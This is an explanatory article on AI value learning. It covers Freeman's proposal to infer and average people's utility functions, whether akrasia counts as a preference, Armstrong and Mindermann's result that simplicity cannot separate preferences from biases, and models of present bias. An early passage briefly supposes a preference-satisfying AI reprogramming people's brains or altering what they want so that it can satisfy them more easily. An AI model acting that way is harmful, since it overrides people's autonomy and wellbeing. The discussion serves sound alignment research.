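# AI systems that average people's inferred preferences, and which preferences count as real

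## The scheme and the question it raises

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. One proposal is to build a system that infers each person's preferences from their behaviour, instead of having designers write its goals. The system would then act to satisfy those preferences as far as it can, on a weighted average over everyone. Tim Freeman set out an early version of this idea, with program code, in 2007. In 2011 he warned that people often act against their own better judgement, and that a system that learns from behaviour may mistake these lapses for things they want and supply more of them.

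The proposal responds to the difficulty of writing a safe goal for a powerful AI system. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed ideas for controlling AI systems at or above the human level. They found a consensus that classical utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about the most happiness and the least suffering, makes a poor goal for such systems. A system with that goal might reprogram people's brains so that they felt the greatest possible pleasure all the time and did nothing else. If a system learns its goals from people, designers don't have to write the rule themselves. But a system that aims only to satisfy preferences could still alter people until they wanted whatever is easiest to supply. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which preferences the system follows.

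### Utility and expected utility

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. Suppose Ana ranks a week by the sea above a week in the mountains, and both above a week at home. The numbers 1, 0.7 and 0 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 3 and 2, because so far only the order matters.

The spacing begins to matter once outcomes are uncertain. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

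EU(a) = Σ P(x | a) · u(x)

Here a is the action, x runs over the outcomes, and P(x | a) is the probability of x if the person does a. If Ana's seaside booking has an 80% chance of going ahead, and she stays at home otherwise, then on the first set of numbers the booking is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. That is more than the 0.7 of a guaranteed week in the mountains. At a 60% chance, the booking is worth only 0.6, so the mountains are the better choice. The same calculation can be used in reverse to measure utility. On a scale where the seaside is 1 and home is 0, Ana's utility for the mountains is the chance of the seaside at which she has no preference between the gamble and the mountains.

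John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this works for anyone whose choices among gambles meet four conditions. The person must be able to compare any two gambles, and her preferences must not run in a circle. Mixing two gambles with the same third one must not reverse her ranking of them, and no outcome may be so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. Someone who meets these conditions chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales such as Celsius and Fahrenheit, so doubling all of Ana's numbers would not change her choices.

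For the same reason, we cannot tell from the numbers whether Ana wants the seaside more than her friend Ben does. Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, accepts that expected utility theory gives no comparison between people, but points out that it is only one of many theories of choice. Hausman (1995), in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, insists that a utility marks where an outcome stands in someone's ranking and is not some further good that people have more or less of. He also distinguishes how well satisfied two people's preferences are from how well off the two people are. A system that maximises preference satisfaction could still leave people badly off.

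Having a utility function does not commit anyone to utilitarianism. As Sotala and Yampolskiy note, a utility function is a general device for choosing between actions, and even an egoist can have one. They are more doubtful that ordinary people do. Human desires change over time and violate the consistency conditions a utility function requires, and several competing systems in the mind, only some of which resemble a utility function, seem to drive decisions. Freeman's practical answer to such doubts was that a machine has to model people as wanting something if it is to do what they want, and he knew of no better model than a utility function.

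### Observe, infer, average

The scheme has three steps. The system observes people. For each person i, it settles on a utility function uᵢ that makes sense of what that person has done. It then takes the action with the highest expected value of

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

where n is the number of people and wᵢ is the weight the designers give to person i. Dividing by the total weight turns this sum into an average, and the division changes no decision so long as the list of people stays the same. It could change decisions if the system were able to bring new people into existence, which is the case where Freeman himself saw trouble.

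Freeman called his paper "Using Compassion and Respect to Motivate an Artificial Intelligence" and defended it on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and its consequences. In *UCaRtMaAI paper*, Freeman (2007) explained why he wanted to sum utilities over people. A system that serves many people will routinely have to choose between helping one and helping another, so it has to compare their utilities. He pointed out that people make such comparisons all the time. Nearly everyone would agree, for example, that one person's wish to stay alive tomorrow is greater than another's wish to eat dinner. He put everybody's utilities on one bounded scale so that they could be added, and he weighted harm to a person more heavily than help. In *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility*, Freeman (2007) said he aimed to leave the vast majority of people no worse off than if the machine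 had not been built.

Suppose the system can give Ana and Ben either a faster video service or a quiet room to work in, and both people have a weight of 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, Ben's utilities are 0.4 for the video service and 0.6 for the room. Ana spends most evenings watching videos but believes she ought to be writing her thesis. If the system infers her preference from how she spends her evenings, and assigns her 0.8 for the video service and 0.3 for the room, the video service wins by 1.2 to 0.9. If it follows her judgement instead, and assigns her 0.3 for the video service and 0.8 for the room, the room wins by 1.4 to 0.7. Misreading Ana can therefore also deprive Ben of the room, even though the system read his preferences correctly.

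Peter (2007), in *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, a review on the Bayesian Investor blog, thought the paper came close to what people would need if computing power were unlimited, but objected that Freeman had adjusted the design to fit present-day intuitions, for instance about whether the machine pays the grocer. Peter argued that if property rights do serve people, a system that had correctly inferred their utility functions would work that out unaided, and saw no reason to refuse something better if the system found it. Yet Peter could find no clear explanation in the paper of how the system would infer a utility function from behaviour, which weakens the argument about the grocer because it depends on that step. Freeman conceded that the paper needed revision and had not yet made sense to anyone he had not explained it to in person.

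Researchers continued to consider the general approach after the paper was published. Sotala and Yampolskiy treated Freeman's algorithm as an instance of value learning, along with a proposal by Daniel Dewey in which the machine starts from a probability distribution over the utility functions people might have and looks for the best match. They counted value learning among the most promising long-term approaches to safe AI.

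By 2026, a cruder but related scheme is in everyday use. To train a chat assistant, developers collect ratings from many people, often as choices between two answers. They fit a model that predicts which answers people will favour, then adjust the assistant until its answers score well on that model. The model plays roughly the role of U in the formula. Developers commonly fit a single model to everyone's ratings, so nobody openly decides how much each person's ratings count, and people who rate more often tend to count for more. Pooling ratings this way also assumes that one person's liking can offset another's dislike. Kopec and Wang, in *Preferences & Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, slides for a Harvard course, remark that computer scientists often assume such comparisons between people are possible. A rating also records what someone liked at the time, so a student may give top marks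 to an assistant for writing an essay she had firmly intended to write herself.

### Freeman's remark of 2011

Freeman returned to his scheme in 2011, in the comments under Luke Muehlhauser's post "What is Metaethics?". Metaethics asks what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. The commenters were arguing over whether a person could have an objective reason to change what she prefers. Freeman doubted that the concept of morality added anything useful to the concept of preference. He defined a person's preference as everything that drives her behaviour when she is not acting on false beliefs, planning badly or moving without purpose, as in a seizure. Another commenter thought it simpler to say that people have several utility functions, some of which gain by weakening others, and gave the urge to procrastinate as an example.

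The point mattered to Freeman because he had a specification for an AI that would infer everyone's preferences and pursue a weighted average of them. Akrasia is acting freely against one's own present judgement of what is best to do, and the AI would serve him badly if it counted his akrasia as one of his preferences. He preferred to class akrasia as a failure of purposeful action, which would keep it out of the utility function. More generally, he thought that whatever the system gives a person as her preference should be something stable about her that she will still want when she gets it. He also warned that the design had many bugs he had not written up, and asked people not to implement it.

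In the same comment he raised a difficulty for his own position. If akrasia has no cure, it is hard to say in what sense he wants to do worthwhile things but akrasia stops him. An observer could equally conclude that he enjoys talking about worthwhile things and does not want to do them. He tentatively replied that he would certainly want a cure if one were available, and that perhaps this was the preference that mattered. The reply has some force, since a person who would take the cure differs from one who would refuse it. But until someone offers the cure, a system that infers preferences from behaviour may not distinguish them. Akrasia also may not be purposeless in the way a seizure is, since someone who puts off a thesis by watching videos still picks the good ones.

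Another exchange in the thread clarifies what Freeman meant by "stable". A commenter had received a pay rise, used the money to take up scuba diving, and then found that losing weight mattered more and certain foods appealed less. The commenter saw this as a clear case of changed preferences. Freeman called the new diet a strategy, because its purpose was to support the diving. If food had different effects on the body, the diet would probably change, but the wish to dive would remain. On this view, a preference can be stable while nearly everything a person does about it changes. But even a preference that has lasted for years may be gone by the time it is satisfied. A man may want a sports car for two decades and discover, when it is delivered, that he no longer cares about driving.

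### Three questions about a "real" preference

The claim that akrasia is not one of Freeman's real preferences, which is one way to put his point, combines three questions. The first is whether a person has the preference. The second is whether she endorses it and does not regard it as something in her way. The third is whether it deserves weight when someone else, or a machine, decides what to do. Psychology can go a long way towards answering the first question. The third is a moral question, and the second is somewhere between the two.

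The answers can differ. Ana does feel drawn to the videos, and that pull predicts how she spends her evenings better than her resolutions do, but she disowns it. A patient who has never heard of a certain drug has no preference for it, but a doctor who prescribes it may be doing what the patient would ask for if she knew the facts.

Cruelty is the awkward case for Freeman's two conditions. Suppose Ben has wanted for years to see a neighbour humiliated. He has thought about it calmly, he has no wish to be rid of the desire, and he would enjoy the event when it came. The want is real, stable and his own, and he would still have it when the humiliation happened. Most people would nonetheless say it deserves no weight. The formula cannot exclude it, because the weight wᵢ applies to Ben and not to his individual wants. A designer who wants to exclude it must either lower Ben's weight, which also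 reduces the influence of all his other preferences, or edit his utility function, which then no longer simply records what he prefers.

Separating whether a preference exists from how much weight it should get also helps with akrasia. Freeman objected to a powerful system giving weight to his lapses and promoting them, but his solution was to deny that lapses are preferences at all. He did not need to go that far. A system that ignores Ana's pull towards the videos will predict that she is at her desk at eight in the evening, and it will usually be wrong. Freeman made a similar point himself when he told the other commenter that, however many utility functions a person has, one must combine them somehow to predict what she will do. But a system does not have to promote everything it uses for prediction. It could include the pull in its model of Ana's behaviour and leave it out of the utility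 function it maximises for her. To do so, it would have to distinguish the pull from the preferences it should promote, and both affect what she does in the evenings it observes.

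## Inferring a utility function from behaviour

A system needs a way to divide Ana's behaviour into what she wants and what gets in the way if it is to leave her pull towards the videos out of the utility function it maximises for her. In Freeman's 2007 method, the system looks for the simplest account of people's minds that would produce the behaviour it has observed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity is not enough to make this division, even if the system knows what a person would do in every possible situation. Most replies to them add an assumption about people that no observation of behaviour could establish.

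### Freeman's method

In Freeman's design, the system generates many candidate explanations of what it has observed and gives each one a probability. Each candidate covers everyone. For each person, it posits a mind-state (whatever is in her head at a given moment), a procedure that computes her beliefs from that mind-state, and a utility for each situation. The system doesn't have to settle on one candidate. Every candidate that works contributes to the result in proportion to its probability, and the simple ones contribute the most. A candidate can describe what people have in common once and reuse that description, so what the system learns about Ben's mind also bears on Ana's.

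Wei Dai, another member of the SL4 list, tested the method on the example of a man who asks the machine to get him an apple. What the man wants depends on what he expects the machine to do when it hears him, which depends on what the machine believes about his expectations, and so on without end. Freeman replied that his algorithm goes round this loop only once. It infers the man's beliefs from his mind-state, including what he thinks the machine is about to do. Any further rounds would have to be part of the account of his beliefs, and the preference for simple explanations limits how many there can be. Freeman said that whether the man wants the machine to buy the apple or pick it depends on how the man and everyone else have behaved before. Freeman added that he could not run the algorithm in his head to find out.

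Dai also objected that behaviour cannot fix the size of a person's utilities, since their unit is arbitrary. Freeman answered with his bounded scale, on which utilities are whole numbers, for example from 0 to 1023. Multiplying them by a constant often pushes a number past the maximum, so the explanation fails and is excluded from the result. But a utility function that uses only the numbers from 0 to 500 still fits on the scale after doubling.

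Freeman also needed a finite time horizon, because he did not know how to limit the search without one. A correspondent suggested that the machine should instead discount future utility at a steady rate. Freeman objected that if it discounts by 10% a year while the economy grows by 20%, a dollar saved for a year buys more discounted utility than a dollar spent now. The same is true the next year, so the machine puts off every benefit until circumstances change. He thought the machine might estimate how to discount along with utilities. But each extra quantity it estimates gives it another way to explain the same choice. If Ana chooses £50 today over £60 next month, she may care little about next month, or she may have a bill to pay this week.

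### The speed prior

Freeman took his probabilities from the speed prior. A prior is the probability a reasoner gives each hypothesis before looking at the evidence. In this case the hypotheses are computer programs that print the data. The best-known prior over programs, due to Ray Solomonoff, depends on length alone: a program p that is |p| bits long gets the weight 2^(−|p|), so each extra bit halves it. No algorithm can compute that prior exactly. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which algorithms can compute, also penalises running time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, describe a speed prior as a distribution that gives low probability to data no program can produce efficiently. They prove that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's version is

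S(x) = Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x)

where x is the data, the sum runs over all programs p that print x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to do so. They also propose a variant with 2^(−|p|) in place of 2^(−2|p|), which penalises length once instead of twice.

Suppose two programs print the same data. One is 10 bits long and takes 1,024 steps, and the other is 15 bits long and takes 4 steps. By length alone, the shorter program gets 32 times the weight of the longer one. Schmidhuber's prior gives it only 4 times the weight, and the variant gives the longer, quicker program 8 times the weight of the shorter one. A "simple" explanation in Freeman's scheme is therefore both short and quick to run.

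The speed prior is based on a postulate in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2000) that the total probability of everything that the most efficient method cannot compute within time t should be inversely proportional to t. *The New AI* argues for this postulate on the grounds that if a machine generates the data, it probably has limited computing resources. A brain certainly does, so the speed prior is a reasonable choice for explaining what people do.

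It also predicts well. Filan and colleagues prove that if some program generates a sequence without randomness and in a reasonable time, the number of errors made by a predictor using either version grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. In general, the time needed to compute Schmidhuber's version grows exponentially, but with enough computing power Freeman's system should become very good at forecasting Ana's evenings. However, two explanations that imply different preferences can produce the same forecasts. More observation won't show which is right, and the simpler one gets more weight whether or not it is right about her.

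In his 2007 review on the Bayesian Investor blog, Peter McCluskey found no clear explanation of how the system would get from behaviour to utility functions, but said the source code, which he had not read, might clarify it. He also thought that people at their best make such judgements by roughly this kind of inference. The code could show how the search runs, but not that the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour gets her preferences right.

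### Telling a fault from a preference

Freeman's definition of preference sets aside false beliefs, poor planning and purposeless behaviour. To apply it, the system must recognise these faults, but it usually cannot do that without already knowing what the person wants.

A person's choice may reflect a false belief rather than a preference for what they chose. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a shopper who picks up a can of anchovies. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. If the system knows that he hates anchovies, it can infer that he has made a mistake. Knowing what someone wants can also help the system recognise poor planning. A chess player who gives away her queen has planned badly if she wants to win, but not if she is letting her nephew win.

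Purposeless behaviour is easy to recognise in a seizure but not in akrasia, which Freeman put in the same class. He said he acts poorly on his preferences when his willpower is low, but this already assumes which option takes willpower. An observer who thought Ana wanted to watch videos would say she needed willpower on the few evenings when she wrote instead.

So the system needs to know the preferences to find the faults, and vice versa. Freeman's solution was to estimate everything together and use simplicity to choose among the combinations.

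### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann put the problem in the language of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act so as to collect reward. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and does the work of a utility function here. A policy π is a complete list of what the person does in every situation. A planner p is whatever turns the one into the other, with all the person's biases and limitations included:

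p(R) = π

The system has only π and must infer both p and R from it. Armstrong and Mindermann make the generous assumption that it already has the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns the reward function into the policy. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces that policy whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Other ambiguities in this kind of inference are less serious. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the person's ranking, and if she plans perfectly, watching her in enough different environments resolves most of the remaining ambiguity. If nobody knows how well she plans, watching her in more environments may not help.

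The five pairs in the table all fit the same evenings, on which Ana watches videos and writes very little. The first two are interpretations her friends might argue about. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three degenerate.

| Planner | Reward function | What would serve Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Plans well | Videos above writing | A faster video service |
| Often gives way to temptation | Writing above videos | A quiet room |
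| Produces the same evenings whatever she wants | Zero for everything | Nothing in particular |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Keeping every evening exactly as it is |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Anything other than what she does now |

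To measure what a wrong choice could cost, Armstrong and Mindermann use regret, the difference between the best result possible under R and the result that a policy achieves. They borrow a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved for machines that receive corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy a machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible:

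max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

In this formula π is the machine's own policy, and π′ ranges over all the policies it could have followed.

A small example shows where the half comes from. Suppose the machine must choose one of two actions on Ana's behalf. The worst mistake is to take an action worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which leaves her 2 worse off. If the machine can't tell which is which, it can toss a coin, and she loses 1 on average, half the maximum. No other rule has a better worst case. The theorem doesn't cover how likely the worst case is. A system with good reason to think some reward functions more likely than others could expect to do much better, and Freeman's prior was meant to provide that reason.

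### Why simplicity does not settle it

The first theorem alone is not alarming, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points and scientists still learn from data by preferring simple curves. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this preference for simplicity fails when the task is to infer a reward function from behaviour. They measure the combined complexity of a planner and reward function by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of both.

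The argument has three premises. First, no pair that fits Ana's behaviour can be much simpler than her policy, because it takes very little code to get the policy from the pair by applying the planner to the reward function. Second, the degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. A programmer who has Ana's policy needs only a few more lines to write a planner that always outputs it, or a reward function that gives 1 whenever an action agrees with it. These two premises imply that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit. Third, a pair people would find reasonable contains much information that the policy does not, so it is more complex and gets less weight.

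The first two premises need a condition on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character name and every other pair takes pages to write out. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the few basic operations in the argument, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign, have short programs. Ordinary programming languages meet that condition.

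They call the third premise a conjecture. They support it partly by pointing to how much detail a reasonable account of someone's biases must contain. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how strong this effect is for a given person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that people disagree about what is rational, both across and within cultures, so any interpretation of Ana's behaviour also reflects the interpreter's choices. Finally, they add that thinkers have looked for a simple rule for getting from behaviour to preferences for thousands of years without finding one. This is weak evidence, since for nearly all of that time nobody was looking for a rule that could be written as a program.

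Even if the conjecture is false and the reasonable pair is as simple as the degenerate ones, one rival remains. Every pair (p, R) has a mirror image (−p, −R), in which the person has the opposite preferences and pursues them with the opposite competence. Both pairs predict the same behaviour, and their complexity differs only by a couple of minus signs. On Freeman's scale, the mirror image of a utility u is 1023 − u. If the two explanations have equal weight, every outcome averages 511.5, and the machine has no reason to choose one action for Ana over another. If one explanation is slightly shorter, it gets more weight; under Schmidhuber's prior, a single extra bit divides a program's weight by four. But which one is shorter may depend on the programming language.

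### Whether counting time helps

Freeman's prior also counts running time, and the degenerate pair with the greedy planner, in the fourth row of the table, is slow. To find the action with the highest reward, the planner has to check every available action, and each check runs Ana's whole policy to see whether she would take that action. With twenty actions available, it runs the policy twenty times, although a single run would have shown which action she takes.

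In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann repeat the argument with two measures that include time. One of them is

Kt(p, R) = length of p's program + length of R's program + log(running time)

taken for whichever programs make the total smallest. The other adds the running time itself instead of its logarithm. Neither measure excludes the pair in which Ana wants nothing. Its planner never looks at the reward function, so it runs about as fast as her policy does. For the two greedy pairs they need an extra assumption, which is that a planner can read the source code of the reward function. It can then recognise that the code is only a wrapper around Ana's policy and run the policy once. They sketch this proof without giving it in full.

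The first measure adds up the same quantities that Filan and colleagues' variant of the speed prior penalises. Schmidhuber's own version counts length twice, which at most doubles the small penalty for a few extra lines of code. So the result very probably extends to the prior Freeman chose, at least for the pair in which Ana wants nothing, provided his system can consider any planner.

The theorem does not apply if the system assumes that everyone plans in one fixed way, given their beliefs, because that assumption excludes the degenerate planners. But the assumption causes problems for people like Ana. If the system assumes she plans sensibly, it can explain her evenings only by her beliefs or her utilities. It must infer either that she thinks the videos will get the thesis written or that she would rather watch videos than write it.

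Armstrong and Mindermann had also heard suggestions to apply the simplicity requirement differently. Limiting only the planner's complexity does not help, because the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the pair with zero reward. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes all the degenerate pairs in the table. But someone could use one of those pairs in half of Ana's situations and another in the rest, and so divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

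### Assumptions that could fill the gap

People regularly judge each other's preferences and lapses, and often agree. Freeman argued, in reply to Dai, that since people can compare one person's utility with another's, there must be an algorithm that does it. By the same reasoning, there should be an algorithm for telling what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann can accept this. They think people can tell what others want because people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and hold that nobody could learn them from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong later set out a programme for using such assumptions to build a person's utility function.

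The most common assumption is that people are approximately rational. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe model how one person understands another by supposing that people plan more or less rationally to reach their goals, given their beliefs, and then working backwards from actions to goals and beliefs. Many machine-learning systems use a version in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

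P(a) ∝ exp(β · value of a)

A higher β means fewer mistakes. For any positive β, the better action is always the more likely one, which excludes the mirror image. It also makes the formula wrong about people who repeatedly make the same mistake. If Ana watches videos on most evenings, the formula implies that she values them more than the alternative, even if watching them is a mistake.

Other researchers model particular faults. A team at MIT wrote a program that infers someone's goal while assuming that she plans only a few steps ahead. It can detect that a friend who is cooking failed to foresee needing two hands to open the refrigerator, and still work out which dish he is making. Baker and colleagues' approach allows for false beliefs and the MIT program for one kind of poor planning, so together they cover much of the first two faults in Freeman's definition. They don't cover akrasia,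 since Ana knows what an evening of videos will do to her thesis. Owain Evans and colleagues have added present bias to models of this kind.

Looking inside the person's head might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, with a very strong hand. She may want to win money from her opponent, Bob, or to lose to him because she is trying to seduce him. She bets, either because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or because she wants Bob and has judged from his confident manner that she will probably lose. The calculation behind the bet is different in each case, so someone who could read it could tell which Alice wants. That observer would still need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner. Freeman's system does not have this kind of access, because it infers mind-states from behaviour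 too.

A system can also learn the planner from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with simulated agents that had systematic biases. They trained a neural network to imitate an agent's planning, either by using some tasks where the reward was already known or by starting the network close to rational planning and letting it adapt. Learning the bias could give better results than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and that loss outweighed the gain. Both versions also depend on an assumption that does not come from the behaviour. In the first, somebody has to label what the agent wants in the training tasks. The system will learn to treat Ana's evenings as lapses if her supervisor supplies those labels, and as choices if her video service does.

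Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA proposal (short for precursor detection, classification and assistance) builds an assumption of competence into its score for each possible utility function. A utility function scores well if it is simple, and if few randomly generated policies would achieve as much by its standard as the person's actual behaviour does. Two of the degenerate pairs score badly. If nothing matters to Ana, every policy does equally well for her, and if she always does what she wants least, almost any other policy would do better. The pair in which she wants to do exactly what she does is harder to exclude, because her behaviour is perfect by that standard. But its utility function is as complicated as her whole policy. If simple policies are more likely to be generated, this complexity roughly cancels the advantage of the perfect fit, and a short utility function that she pursues fairly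 well can score higher. Akrasia is still a problem. Ana's evenings achieve more by the standard of someone who loves videos than by the standard of someone who wants to finish a thesis, so if the two utility functions are equally simple, the video lover's scores higher.

De Font-Reaulx proposes to infer some of a person's values from others. Most people have never done anything that shows how they feel about a scorpion in the bedroom, yet anyone can predict it from their wish to stay healthy. Values are connected in this way because people want many things for the sake of something else. The value of an outcome o is its value in itself, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

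V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −10 and avoiding it at 0, and thinks her risk of catching it is 25% without a vaccination and 5% with one. Her expected value is −2.5 unvaccinated and −0.5 vaccinated, so being vaccinated is worth 2 to her. An ordinary utility function would record the 2 but not the reason for it, so a system that used one might conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated. Recording the reasons would let a system make Freeman's distinction between the scuba diver's diet, which was a strategy, and the wish to dive.

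This method extends a system's errors about someone as readily as its knowledge. If the system gets the sign wrong and infers that Miriam wants the flu, the same formula makes the vaccination worth −2, and every value it derives from there is wrong but consistent with the others. If it has inferred that Ana's basic wish is for entertainment, it can derive that she would like a larger screen. The method also depends on what the person believes. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health, and leaves open whether an AI should help him to smoke. Freeman's definition would not count that wish as a preference, but the system would still have to determine that the false belief was the reason for the smoking.

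Large language models may supply some of the missing assumptions. They learn from an enormous amount of writing in which people explain, excuse and criticise what they and others do, and much of it distinguishes what someone wanted from what they gave in to. They can therefore predict that most readers would call Ana's evenings procrastination. The theorem still holds, because writing is behaviour too, and a system that learns from it has to assume that people are mostly right when they call something a lapse. But that assumption is easy to state, and many people would accept it.

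How well this approach works depends on how much people agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a choice between gambles, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. Even the order of the questions can change what people say about their own values. These differences don't matter much for a seizure or the wrong can of fish, because nearly everyone gives the same answer. People disagree far more about whether a student who watches videos every evening is failing to do what she wants, so the model's answer would depend on whose writing it had learned from.

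## Akrasia and how an inferring system reads it

Ana's evenings of watching videos are a case of akrasia only if, while watching, she thinks it would be better to work on her thesis and is free to do so. A record of her evenings shows neither. It would look the same if she had changed her mind since the morning, could not stop watching, or had never cared about the thesis. A system needs other evidence to tell these cases apart, and the most useful evidence is what she chooses in advance for a future evening.

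### What counts as akrasia

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) begins with people who choose something they consider worse in some way. Jimmy chooses a chocolate mousse over dry cereal, which he thinks is healthier. This is not odd, because he thinks the mousse is the better dessert overall. Joseph, however, is akratic because he does one thing while convinced that another would be better all things considered. For this to count as akrasia, the judgement must be his own and cover everything he thinks relevant, and he must hold it as he acts and be free to follow it.

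Ana is not akratic if she decides at eight o'clock that she has earned a rest. She thought otherwise at breakfast, but she has changed her mind and is now doing what she thinks best. Nor is she akratic if she believes the thesis is due a month later than it is. Her judgement is then based on a false belief, but she is still following it.

Someone who acts under compulsion is not free. R. M. Hare thought that some apparent cases of akrasia were like Medea's, whose passions left her powerless to do what she thought right. J. L. Austin imagined taking two portions of an ice-cream dessert at a college dinner, when there was only one for each guest. He gives in to temptation calmly, without losing control. Gary Watson suggested that someone who acts compulsively is only trying to get rid of a desire, whereas people normally try to satisfy their desires. By that test Ana is not compelled, since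 she looks for videos she will enjoy. Addiction is harder to classify. Nick Heather treats it as a special kind of akrasia, but Edmund Henden objects that addicts may keep taking a drug out of habit after it stops giving them pleasure, and that many try very hard to stop.

Richard Holton argued in 1999 that "weakness of will", which philosophers had used as another name for akrasia, is a different failing. On his account, a weak-willed person too readily drops a resolution, which is an intention she formed to withstand inclinations she expected to feel later. If Ana resolves on Monday to write on Tuesday, and on Tuesday persuades herself that rest would do her more good, she is weak-willed but not akratic. If she made no resolution, and watches videos while thinking she ought to be writing, she is akratic but not weak-willed. Ordinary usage follows neither definition closely. In *What in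 the world is weakness of will?*, Holton and May concluded from experiments that the everyday idea is a loose cluster and that several factors affect when people apply it.

A system could detect Holton's weakness of will more easily than akrasia, because a resolution may leave a trace, such as a calendar entry, that the system can compare with what the person later does. But a mismatch alone does not show weakness of will, since someone who plans a run and then breaks a leg is not weak-willed for staying at home. Holton held that no purely descriptive test identifies when a person should have kept to a plan.

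### Davidson's puzzle

In 1970 Donald Davidson explained why akrasia can seem impossible. He started from two principles that are hard to deny:

1. If someone wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes she is free to do either, then she will intentionally do *a* if she intentionally does either of them.
2. If someone judges that it would be better to do *a* than *b*, then she wants to do *a* more than *b*.

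Suppose Ana watches videos on purpose while believing she is free to write. The first principle implies that she does not want to write more than she wants to watch. The second then implies that she does not judge writing to be better. If both principles are true, nobody is ever akratic, and we can infer what people think best from what they freely do.

Hare accepted that conclusion. He thought that people who claim to be acting against their judgement either cannot help it or are using "ought" to report what others think they should do. Freeman's imagined observer reasoned in much the same way in concluding that Freeman merely enjoyed talking about worthwhile things.

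Davidson was certain that akrasia happens, but he wanted to keep both principles. He therefore distinguished a judgement about which option the reasons favour from an outright conclusion that the option is better. A detective may see that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard and still not conclude that Mustard did it. Similarly, Ana may see that everything she has considered favours writing and still not conclude that writing is better. The second principle covers only the outright conclusion, so she can want the videos more without contradicting herself. Davidson still considered her irrational, because she breaks what he called the principle of continence, the rule that one should do what one judges best on all the available reasons.

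Most later philosophers thought that this left out real cases. Michael Bratman described Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. Sam says without qualification that it would be best not to drink, and drinks anyway. Davidson has to deny that Sam believes what he says. It seems simpler to give up the second principle. Alfred Mele holds that how strongly a person wants something can be out of line with how highly she rates it, for example because rewards that seem near attract her more than she thinks they deserve. But if a want is far enough out of line with her judgement, it starts to look like a force acting on her, and akrasia becomes hard to tell from compulsion.

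### Present bias

Economists have a formula for the extra pull of what is near, usually credited to David Laibson's work of 1997. If uₜ is a person's utility at time t, a plan is worth to her at that time

Vₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

The discount factor δ is usually slightly below 1 and reduces the weight of an outcome by the same proportion for each period of delay. The factor β lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of all future outcomes equally, however distant they are. If β is 1, the person has no present bias. While a plan's burden and benefit are both in the future, β shrinks them by the same proportion and cannot change which is larger. Once the burden is immediate, β shrinks only the benefit, and the person may reverse her choice.

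*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses hyperbolic discounting, which gives an outcome d days away the weight 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1, someone takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's money counts only half as much. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that discounting by a constant factor for each day of delay is the only kind that never causes such reversals.

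People can differ in whether they foresee the reversal. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person who discounts hyperbolically, with k = 1, and can join a gym. Buying the membership has a value of −1, exercising has a value of −16, and the later benefit has a value of 30. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to her, so she prefers it to staying at home. Once she has the membership, exercising for the later benefit is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

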